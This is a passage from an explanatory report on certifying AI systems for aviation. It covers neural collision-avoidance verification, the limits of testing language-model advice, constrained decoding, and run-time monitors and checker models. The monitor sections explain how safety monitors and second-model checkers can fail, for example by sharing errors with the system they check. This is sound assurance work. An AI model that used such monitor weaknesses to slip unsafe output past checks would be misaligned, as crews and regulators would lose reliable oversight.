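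Bak and Tran usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near-collision, even though every advisory was on the list. The original networks, without the rounding, also failed in these encounters. In one case, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near-collision. The angle to the other aircraft had just passed directly behind, where its value jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the switch.

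The list may have been too short. When a slow aircraft turned and still met a fast one, Bak and Tran suggested extending the system's range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. "Clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre, which may be unsafe then. An applicant therefore has to check that every foreseeable situation has an acceptable output, as well as that every output is acceptable in some situation.

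Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions in each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but an average of only 0.07 per batch when the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged. They proved the rounded system safe when the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), a small part of the intended range, which starts at 100 feet per second.

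### What later work on ACAS Xu added

Researchers have since tried to build the required properties into the networks. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes networks that correct their own output when it would break a stated safety rule. The method guaranteed that all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfied the rules that applied to them. But these rules also concern single decisions, so a network can satisfy all of them and still steer an aircraft into a collision over the following minute.

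*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, a 2026 paper on another way to shrink the table, reports that networks match the original table in only about 57% to 70% of the situations that require a manoeuvre. An average over all situations would hide this weakness, because the networks do better where no manoeuvre is needed.

A "Safety Net" corrects the mismatches between the network and the table. Before the system enters service, the developer compares the two and stores the correct advisory wherever they disagree. In flight, the software uses the stored advisory for those situations and the network for the rest. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the network alone loses some of the table's information, while the combination saves memory and keeps the answers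 correct. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), exact agreement with the table amounts to exhaustive verification, because the table is the specification. The corrections also take up memory, so an inaccurate network may save little.

This is a much stronger result than a permitted-output list can give, because it covers the choice of advisory in every situation in the table, though it still depends on the table being right. The same argument would not work for Version A, because nobody has a table of the correct message for every combination of fault, weather, fuel and position, and if the company had one small enough to store, it would not need the model.

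### Learned detection behind ordinary symbols

PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean, is closer to certification than the ACAS Xu networks. It uses cameras and neural networks to find aircraft, birds and parachutes that a pilot might miss. Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, reports that PilotEye can work with any standards-based traffic display. The pilot therefore sees familiar symbols, and the AI determines whether and where they appear.

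If the networks miss a glider, the display may show no traffic, which is a normal screen. If they mistake a cloud for a parachute, the display draws a correct symbol where there is nothing to avoid. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems, so a missed glider should leave the pilot no worse off than before, unless the pilot has come to rely on PilotEye and looks outside less often.

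AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article in a US pilots' association magazine, quotes Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, as saying that the networks are fixed and deterministic. A deterministic system can still miss an aircraft that nobody expected it to miss, although the magazine concludes that this system is "always predictable".

The expected approval date has slipped. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025. By June 2025, the expected date for PilotEye and a helicopter version, both at assurance level C, was the end of that year (AIN, 2025). The FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and AOPA reports that the third was due to begin that summer.

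Neither authority appears to have approved the system since. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, September 2026) lists PilotEye among the AI products that companies are bringing to private and other non-airline flying, but does not announce an approval. Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, has bought Daedalean, which, according to Aerospace Testing International, will continue its civil aviation work alongside new defence projects.

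## Why does the list fail for open-ended output?

Version B of the cockpit assistant writes its own sentences, so the company has no list to give the authority. Others are planning similar systems. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from China Southern Airlines, describes a model that would use radio calls, radar tracks and sensor data to write procedural steps, risk alerts and answers to questions.

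The company could still try to build a list by collecting everything version B might write and asking pilots to review it. That plan fails because of four problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

### Too many texts to read

Suppose the advice is 30 tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is:

50,000³⁰ = 5³⁰ × 10¹²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴¹

Nearly all of these texts are nonsense that version B would never produce. But if just ten tokens made sense at each step, 10³⁰ texts would remain. With only two, there would still be 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 2,000 years without a break. Doubling the advice to 60 tokens would square the number of texts.

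A list can work even when there are many possible outputs. Fewer than 1,000 tests were enough for version A's 111,449 screens because testers could group the screens. The company would need similar groups for version B.

### The same words in a different situation

Whether advice is safe depends on the state of the aircraft. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, built a simulated cockpit from the handbooks of two light aircraft to test language models on emergencies. The procedures for one of them, the Cessna 172S, include these contrasts:

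| Action | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the master switch | There is an electrical fire in flight | The pilot is making a forced landing and is not yet sure of reaching the ground safely |
| Restart the engine | The engine has simply stopped | The engine has been on fire |
| Open the cabin vents | An electrical fire is completely out | The fire may still be burning |
| Turn off the second avionics bus | The voltage is low and the aircraft is clear of cloud | The voltage is low and the aircraft is in cloud |

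An evaluator therefore has to approve each pairing of a situation with a text. Version A has the same difficulty, but its engineers can write a condition beside each of the 40 messages. They can't do that for version B, whose sentences don't exist until the fault occurs. If they distinguish 1,000 situations, version A has 40,000 pairings and version B has about a trillion, even with only two sensible tokens at each step.

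General knowledge can also be a poor guide to a particular aircraft. Yuan and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models in failed runs and found that all four sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while the electrical fire warning was still on. The Cessna procedure forbids this until the fire is out, even though venting smoke might be sensible in a kitchen.

Reliability can vary with the phase of flight too. *PilotBench* (2026) tested how well 41 models predicted an aircraft's next position and attitude. Their errors were smallest in cruise and largest in climb, so good results in cruise would be weak evidence that advice given just after take-off is reliable.

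### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Similar sentences cannot stand in for one another in a test the way nearby altitudes can. The Cessna instruction after an engine fire is "Do not attempt to restart the engine." Removing the first two words reverses the instruction. "Divert now" and "Land at the nearest suitable airport" share no words but call for much the same action.

Testers could group texts by meaning instead, but they would need a reliable way to decide which texts mean the same thing to a pilot. People cannot sort a billion texts this way. Another language model could do it quickly, but the company would then need evidence that the second model was right.

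Small changes to the input can also matter. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Specialists also selected 1,000 variations, such as an addition to the patient's medical history, that should have made no difference to the advice. Every model performed worse on the variations. So a tester who finds good advice for one case can't assume the model will do as well on another that a doctor would consider equivalent.

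### What the text leaves out

After a hydraulic failure, version B might display: "Hydraulic system lost. The runway ahead is open. The wind is light." All three sentences could be true. But if the aircraft now needs more runway than usual and the text doesn't mention it, the aircraft may run off the end.

A reviewer who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no part of the output to inspect. In version A, conventional software can detect that message 12 is absent when the hydraulic pressure is low, because engineers have written down when the message applies. To do the same for version B, they would need to specify everything the crew ought to know in every situation. The company has no such specification, which is partly why it is using a language model.

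Omissions are common in medical tests of language models. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary in a blinded review of AI-written summaries for 25 hospital admissions. Lin's software proposed the omissions, and at least one of two clinicians confirmed each one. *IatroBench* (2026) compares harm from omissions with harm from wrong advice in six models. Omissions scored worse in every model, averaging 0.79 to 2.28, compared with 0.09 to 0.61 for wrong advice. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, and another model from the same family had the best omission score, so the ranking of the models deserves less weight than the finding that omissions scored worse in all six.

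### Why the same input can produce different text

Even with random sampling off, the output can change because processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which affects rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in order to batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and to save time, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same question may therefore get a different answer when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If the batch is exactly the same, the calculation gives the same result every time.

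*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. After the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts singly and in batches of 32, and compared its top-scoring token at 32,640 steps. The token changed at 320 steps in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, at 45 in a more precise 16-bit format, and at none in 32-bit arithmetic. The bfloat16 rate is only about 1% per step, but if the changes were independent, a 60-token message would have a 45% chance of containing at least one change.

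Testers could easily miss the effect of batch size. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, it made no difference with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps. A company that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable.

The differences can affect whether an answer is correct. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always with random sampling off. Across these combinations, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 but did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic.

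Developers can solve this problem by using 32-bit arithmetic, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation, or software that fixes the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such an option to SGLang, a program for running language models. Solving the problem should be easier for an aircraft manufacturer than for a cloud provider, because an onboard computer can have fixed hardware and process one request at a time.

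### Why repeatability is not assurance

Repeatability helps engineers investigate bad advice, but a successful test applies only to the exact input tested. A slightly different fuel quantity is a new input and may produce different text. If the advice is wrong for some combination of fault and weather, a repeatable system will give the same wrong advice on every aircraft that encounters it.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training a model to widen the gap between the scores of its top two tokens, so that rounding would change the choice less often. The training rewarded a wider gap whether or not the top token was correct. The share of answers that varied with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

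### How often current models make mistakes

The emergency tests by Yuan and colleagues are the closest available measure of how well a model could do version B's job. Twelve models each attempted 73 tasks three times. In every run, the model read the instruments and operated the switches while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft. A run counted as a success only if the model finished the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule.

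The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks. If every task had been equally difficult and the runs independent, it would have done so on about 38% (0.726³). Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks.

Across all the models, 30.6% of model-task combinations produced both successes and failures. Some of this variation may come from random sampling, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.2. Making the models repeatable would cause each of these combinations to always succeed or always fail, with no guarantee of which.

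Most mistakes were omissions. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical result, such as restoring engine power, but skipped other required steps. GPT-5.6-sol carried out 88% of the steps it had omitted in another run of the same task, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of its omissions.

Safety violations were rarer, at 2.7% of GPT-5.6-sol's runs. If a relevant failure occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, as in the earlier example, that gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ violations per flight hour, nearly three times the limit for a major failure condition. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a safety rule in 0.5% of runs, which would meet the limit for a major failure condition but be 50 times the limit for a hazardous one. However, that figure reflects about one violation in 219 runs, which is far too few to establish such a low rate.

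These figures probably overstate the errors of a finished product, because the models had only what they had learned in training, while a real assistant would have the handbook and checklists for its aircraft. Newer models may also do better. But some of the omitted steps were ones that the same model completed in other runs, and a handbook would not necessarily prevent those omissions.

Models also make mistakes when they only have to choose an answer. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and ground operations. The best, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly. Aviation professionals scored about 95%, but that figure comes from an informal conference quiz that few people took. Brooker and Hughes found that some of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key, so the gap may be smaller.

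In medicine, Wu and colleagues asked 29 physicians to rate 4,249 possible actions across their 100 cases. They then tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

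The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, which is worse than following any of the models. That comparison matters when a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist. It is less relevant to version B, because a crew without the assistant still has its checklists and training.

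Clinical advice can also change between runs. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* describes a test in which researchers gave models each of four cases five times. Individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. The cases required difficult decisions without a single right answer, so a change was not necessarily a mistake. But a doctor who asked once would not know that the model might have recommended something else.

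Results are steadier when a model chooses from fixed labels, as version A does. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports that any two of three runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 classifications. Average performance was similar across the runs, although each pair differed on 14 to 20 labels.

### Does conventional software have the same problem?

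A defender of version B could object that nobody lists every state of conventional software either. A program that reads ten 64-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹³) possible inputs, far more than the 10¹⁴¹ strings that version B could write. Authorities approve such programs on the basis of the programs' rules, and the defender could ask why they shouldn't approve version B in the same way.

The objection is right that having 10¹⁴¹ possible outputs does not by itself prevent approval. If it did, conventional software could not be approved either. An evaluator can approve an altimeter because its conversion formula determines every reading, and engineers can trace the formula to the code that applies it. To make the same argument for version B, the company would have to state the rule that determines its advice.

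It could point to the calculation that produces each token. This rule is exact and covers every input, but nobody can trace its arithmetic to a requirement about hydraulic failures or runway lengths.

The company could instead point to the instructions it gives the model, such as "Always mention a longer landing distance after a hydraulic failure." An engineer can review that instruction, but the model may not follow it. Yuan and colleagues told every model to finish only after completing every applicable step, and warned them that normal instrument readings did not mean the procedure was complete. Most failed runs still ended with steps missing.

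*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) accepts that DO-178C's links between requirements and code break down for AI systems, and proposes applying similar discipline to the model's instructions. Each instruction document would define success, explain how people will check the outputs and state when the document needs review. This would help an evaluator find gaps in the instructions, but it would not show that the model follows them.

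The company can only make a statistical claim, for example that version B gives acceptable advice in 99.9% of hydraulic failures. Such a claim could be true and useful, but unlike a rule, it depends on how many cases the company tested and how closely they resemble those that crews will meet.

### Exclude it, or begin where mistakes are cheap?

Some people in aviation conclude that such systems should stay out of critical functions. Jon Thorland, who leads autonomy and AI work at the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, argues in Honeywell Aerospace's *The Growing Use of AI in Aviation* that a system with unpredictable outputs has no place on an aircraft, including a black box that is right 95% of the time and vague the rest. But Honeywell is researching digital assistants for busy phases of flight, so he objects to systems that nobody can explain and verify rather than to AI in general.

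Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly in *Building Trust in the Skies* that language models used alone are unsuitable as primary decision-makers in aviation safety, because a model can invent a procedure and give the reader no way to trace it to a source. They would allow a model that draws its answers from a structured database of aviation facts. Brooker and Hughes exclude safety-critical functions from their proposals.

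The FAA's presentation *New ATM Requirement* (2024) describes a proposed certification framework for AI in which the rigour of certification varies with intended use, criticality and risk. The framework's first version covers only uses with low safety impact. The presentation also says that machine learning is better suited to problems where mistakes have minor consequences. This matches industry practice at the time. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) found that AI in aviation was concentrated in the cabin and other non-critical tasks.

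Under both positions, version B's landing advice would stay out of the cockpit for now. They differ on modest uses, such as summarising the weather at the destination. For these, the FAA's approach seems more reasonable, because a clumsy summary may cause the crew little trouble and the original report is still available.

But the approach works only if a low-risk system stays within its low-risk function. The company could remove the runway message from version A's list, but it can't restrict version B that way. Even if the company describes version B as a weather summariser, the system could end a summary with "Conditions are suitable for landing", and a crew might act on that. An authority that wants to classify version B by its intended function therefore needs evidence that something prevents the system from giving other advice.

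## Can generated output be confined or checked before it is shown?

A developer can try to keep version B within its function by limiting what it can put on the screen. Separate software can also check each output and block any that fail. The two methods work best together, because software can check a number in a known position much more easily than the same number somewhere in a paragraph.

### Five ways to confine the output

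This table runs from the tightest design to the loosest and shows how each might respond to the same hydraulic failure.

| What the model does | What the crew might see | What the design guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects an approved message | "Hydraulic system lost. Run checklist. Expect longer landing distance." | Engineers wrote every word | Whether this message fits the situation |
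| Retrieves approved text | The hydraulic failure page from the aircraft's manual | The text matches the manual word for word | Whether this is the right page |
| Fills slots in a template | "Hydraulic system lost. Longer runway at [airport], [distance] miles [direction]." | The fixed words, and the type and range of each value | Whether the values are true |
| Composes a screen from approved components | A warning box, a map and a list of airports | Each component is legible and behaves as designed | Whether the screen includes everything the crew needs |
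| Writes under a grammar | "Hydraulic system lost. Divert to [airport] because the runway is longer." | The finished text follows the grammar | Whether the advice is right and complete |

### Selecting a message or a page

Version A already selects from a list. The list needs an entry such as "No advice", or the model will have to show an unsuitable message when none applies. Even with that entry, restricting a model to a list can make it worse at declining to give advice.

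*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested whether three small language models could choose the right one of ten software tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The models either wrote freely or were restricted to a single line containing only a tool name or "None". The restriction improved their choices whenever a suitable tool was available. When there wasn't one, it made them worse at answering "None" in four of six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. Part of the loss came from stopping the models after one line, which left no room for an explanation. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

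Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that models about equally good at choosing the right function can differ in how well they decline when none applies. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B called the right function 55.5% and 54.5% of the time. When no function applied, Llama declined 79% of the time and Mistral only 46%. The company therefore has to test "No advice" separately, because a system that always advises something could still have a good average score.

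Showing a retrieved page word for word prevents unfaithful paraphrase, but the system can still pick the wrong page. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) reports strong results when a question uses the same terms as the source document and weaker results when it uses different ones. In the cockpit, a fault code can often identify the right page, and conventional software can look it up without a model. A model would be most useful when a pilot describes a symptom in ordinary words, such as "a burning smell near the galley", but retrieval is also least reliable for such descriptions.

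The system should also retrieve complete procedures. If it shows only "Open the cabin vents", the text matches the manual, but the crew can't see the preceding line, which says to wait until the fire is out. The manual may also be wrong, and Iyengar and colleagues point out that retrieval passes on errors in its source documents.

### Filling in a template

Suppose the template is "Longer runway at [airport], [distance] miles [direction]." The software accepts 20 nearby airports, whole-number distances from 1 to 200 miles and eight compass directions, which allows 20 × 200 × 8 = 32,000 sentences. Each airport has only one correct distance and direction, so at most 20 of those sentences are true.

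The company can remove almost all of the false ones by having conventional software supply the numbers, as with version A's landing distance. The model then chooses only the airport, and it may still choose a poor one.

If the model must supply a value, a narrow type can make it more accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked models to join the last letters of several names. Rules that excluded impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters for four names, improved accuracy by up to 17.4% and helped more consistently than rules about format alone. But like version A's range rules, they still allow plausible mistakes.

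### Composing a screen

*LLM-Driven Accessible Interface* (Jerry, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that builds screens from approved parts. In its example, a patient with a mild cognitive disability and a hearing impairment has just had a remote consultation. The doctor wrote that the patient should take 400 mg of ibuprofen every eight hours unless it causes stomach discomfort.

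The system reads the patient's profile, which activates fixed rules such as "use plain language", "divide instructions into steps" and "add pictograms". A language model rewrites the note under those rules. Automatic checks then look for text that is hard to read, changes the meaning or adds unsupported claims. If a check fails, the system regenerates the text or sends it to a person. Finally, conventional software puts the text into layout templates that meet accessibility standards, and the system records which need, rule and standard led to each change.

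The templates are the strongest part of this design because developers can test them before any patient uses them. Checking meaning is harder, because the rewritten note could omit "unless it causes stomach discomfort" and still appear on a screen with large buttons, high contrast and clear steps. Jerry and colleagues do not report how often their checks catch such an omission. They have not yet tested the system with users, and they acknowledge that controlling a model through its instructions leaves some variability.

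For a cockpit, the company would also have to limit the number of layouts, because it would need to evaluate them all. If a model could place any six of 12 components in any order, it could produce 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 665,280 layouts. If the model could choose only three components and the software fixed their order, there would be 220.

### How a grammar blocks words

A grammar is a set of rules for building permitted texts. A very tight one for the cockpit assistant might require every text to consist of "Hydraulic system lost.", then "Divert to" or "Continue to", then one of 20 airports. An evaluator could read all 40 texts it permits. If the company adds "because" followed by free text, version B can again write anything there. Many grammars in everyday use are this loose. A grammar for JSON, a common data format, controls brackets and field names but usually lets a text field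 contain any words.

Constrained generation enforces the grammar while the model writes. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure. Before each new token, a separate program checks which tokens in the vocabulary could legally continue the text so far. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, and the software draws from those that remain. If Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens, each of them has a new probability of:

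q(token) = p(token) / Z

Suppose version B has written "Hydraulic system lost." and the right advice is to divert. For simplicity, treat each word as one token:

| Next word | Original probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perhaps | 60% | No | 0% |
| Divert | 30% | Yes | 30 / 40 = 75% |
| Continue | 10% | Yes | 10 / 40 = 25% |

Masking makes both the right word and the dangerous one, "Continue", much more likely. If the software instead let the model write freely and rejected any text that broke the grammar, the crew would see "Continue" 10% of the time and "Advice unavailable" 60% of the time. With masking, they always get advice, and it is wrong 25% of the time. A company that worries more about misleading information than missing information might prefer rejection. Lee's results show a similar effect. The grammar turned 698 wrong answers into a correct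 "None", but in 545 of those cases the model had previously given no readable answer, so the grammar had repaired the output rather than the model's judgement.

Masking also checks only the next token. Suppose the model gives "Continue" a 60% chance and "Divert" 40%. After "Continue", it would write "only if the runway is dry" 95% of the time and "to", followed by an airport, 5% of the time. After "Divert", it would always write "to". If the grammar has no rule for "only if", the software still chooses "Continue" 60% of the time, then forces "to" and drops the condition. Without masking, only 7% of the model's outputs that fit the grammar would begin with "Continue" (0.03 / (0.03 + 0.40)). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves more generally that the finished text always obeys the grammar, but its probabilities can differ from those of the unmasked outputs that fit the grammar.

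The guarantee applies only to finished text. It does not ensure that the model will finish or that the result will be correct, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out. A length limit could cut a warning short, so the display should reject any text that stops before the grammar allows it to end.

### What grammars do to accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much a grammar harms a model's answers. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In six models with downloadable weights, asking reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement reduced it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when they were only asked. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse under enforcement. Its score on competition mathematics was 2.7 points below its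 free-form score when it was only asked to write in XML, another data format, and 59.4 points below when a grammar enforced XML.

Verma found a much larger drop in accuracy from enforcing the output format in one model and almost none in another. On 200 school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when a grammar enforced it. Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 95.1% to 93.9%.

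Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking does no harm in a fair comparison, which holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and applies the grammar only to the final answer. If the grammar permits the right answer, masking divides that answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. In their tests of combined format and validity rules, constrained answers were consistently more accurate than unconstrained ones.

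Their proof is sound, but it depends on both conditions. A grammar that applies from the first token can change the reasoning, which may explain some of the large losses, although Verma did not establish the cause. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) supports this explanation because it found that models recovered their accuracy when they could reason freely before filling in the required structure. The company could therefore let version B reason in text that the crew never sees and apply the grammar only to the advice.

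A grammar can also exclude the right answer. *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) tested small models that wrote database queries under an incomplete grammar. The gaps in the grammar hurt the stronger models, which already wrote valid queries without it. In the cockpit, a grammar that requires every output to end with an airport could not produce "Land in the nearest field", even if no airport were within reach.

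The performance loss varies so much between models that an applicant would have to test the exact model and grammar it plans to install instead of relying on a published average. It would have to repeat the test when either changes.

### Monitors that can take over

A run-time monitor checks the output of a complex function while the system is operating. The main aviation standard for this approach is F3269, from the standards body ASTM. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out an architecture with these parts:

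- **Complex function:** the part that is hard to assure, such as a neural network.
- **Input manager:** the part that handles the incoming data.
- **Safety monitor:** a check for unsafe behaviour.
- **Switch:** the part that disconnects the complex function when the monitor detects a problem.
- **Recovery function:** a fallback that takes over.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must never bank more than 45 degrees. The drone can roll at 20 degrees per second, and the monitor and switch need a quarter of a second to act. In that time the bank angle could grow by 5 degrees, so the monitor has to intervene at 40 degrees or earlier. A simple autopilot then levels the wings.

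This approach appeals to developers because the safety argument depends on the monitor, switch and fallback. These must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires, but the neural network does not need the usual development evidence. The standard also allows the developer to upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval work. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as preventing any unexpected behaviour left in the learned component from affecting safety.

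ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft, though the standard says that parts of it may apply to crewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA, Boeing and DLR, explained the reasoning behind a revision in a paper. Their involvement shows interest from a regulator and a large manufacturer, but it doesn't mean the FAA would accept such a monitor for a cockpit assistant.

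The monitor also needs evidence that it works correctly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones. In the paper's simplest example, a thermostat averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heat on if the average is below 18°C and off if it is above 21°C. Copilot translates such rules into the programming language C, and a second tool tries to prove that the C program behaves exactly as the rules say. The tool found several errors in the translation. In one, the C version of a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0.

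This proof covers only the translation of the rule into a program. If an engineer wrote 28°C instead of 18°C in the rule, the tool would still prove that the program follows it, and the room would overheat. Scott and colleagues treat choosing the right rule as a separate problem, and for a cockpit assistant it is much harder than the translation.

### When every error is known in advance

The collision-avoidance safety nets described earlier avoid that problem by storing the correct advisory wherever the network would get it wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests the idea on two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. One advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents. Each has a table that gives the best advisory for every situation on a grid.

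The researchers trained the networks on the complete table and then tested them on the same table. They wanted the networks to memorise it, because it contained every situation in which the system would use them. Testing a network on its training data is normally a serious mistake, since the network can memorise that data and fail on anything new.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
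| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems agree with their tables in every listed situation and need less than a tenth of a millisecond per advisory on a workstation.

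The study makes a better case for the guarantee than for the saving in memory. It compares its two simplified systems with a much fuller table-based ACAS X, which needs at least 4 GiB. Storing the best advisories for the simplified systems in a plain table, at one byte per situation, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than either safety net as built. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB. A full ACAS Xu would have roughly 10,000 times as many situations in each part of its table, so its safety net would also be far larger.

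The guarantee also applies only to the points on the grid. Real aircraft encounter situations between those points. The software rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blended the values of neighbouring points. The study leaves a guarantee for the spaces between points to future work.

Version B, like version A, has no such table, so its monitor would have to detect mistakes that no one has seen before.

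### Checking a number and checking advice

Suppose version B writes "Divert to the longer runway, 40 miles east." If the airport and distance are in template slots, conventional software can use the navigation database to check that the runway exists and how long it is, and calculate the true distance from the aircraft's position. It can also check whether there is enough fuel. At 240 knots, 40 nautical miles take 10 minutes, so an aircraft that burns 40 kg of fuel a minute and needs 1,000 kg in reserve must have at least 1,400 kg on board.

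These checks could all pass even if diverting is a mistake. A storm may be approaching the other airport, or the crew may need to land at once because the hydraulic fluid is feeding a fire. Engineers can add a rule for each danger they think of, but to confirm that diverting is the best action, the monitor would need a complete specification of good advice, which the company lacks.

Some advice lies between these extremes. Yuan and colleagues built a simulated cockpit to test models on emergencies. Its formal description lists the aircraft's components, their valid settings and the conditions for changing them. A monitor with similar rules could reliably block "Open the cabin vents" while the electrical fire warning is on if version B chose the action from a fixed set. If version B instead wrote "Let some fresh air in to clear the smoke", the monitor would have to recognise that this means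 opening the vents.

A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the assistant. If both rely on the same faulty fuel sensor, the monitor could approve a diversion that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to complete. The FAA has a similar concern about identical processors, which can fail together from a common cause.

### A second model as the checker

A language model can read free text, so the company might use one to check version B's advice. The crew sees wrong advice only when version B makes a mistake and the checker misses it:

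P(wrong advice shown) = P(version B is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that version B is wrong)

Suppose version B is wrong in 1 output out of 100 and the checker misses 1 mistake in 100. If the errors are independent, wrong advice reaches the crew in 1 output out of 10,000. But the checker may fail on the same cases as version B. If it misses half of version B's mistakes, wrong advice reaches the crew in 1 output out of 200.

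The difference could decide whether the authority approves the assistant. If relevant failures occur once in 1,000 flight hours, as in the earlier examples, a checker with independent errors lets through 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ pieces of wrong advice per flight hour, which just meets the limit for a hazardous failure condition. With the correlated checker, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, 50 times that limit and acceptable only for a major condition.

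The evidence suggests that a checker's errors correlate with the generator's, especially when a model checks itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers without seeing the earlier conversation. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's leniency, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced it itself. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. These were fairly small models on a difficult visual task, so the 71% figure does not predict the rate for cockpit advice, but it shows that a checker can miss far more than 1 error in 100.

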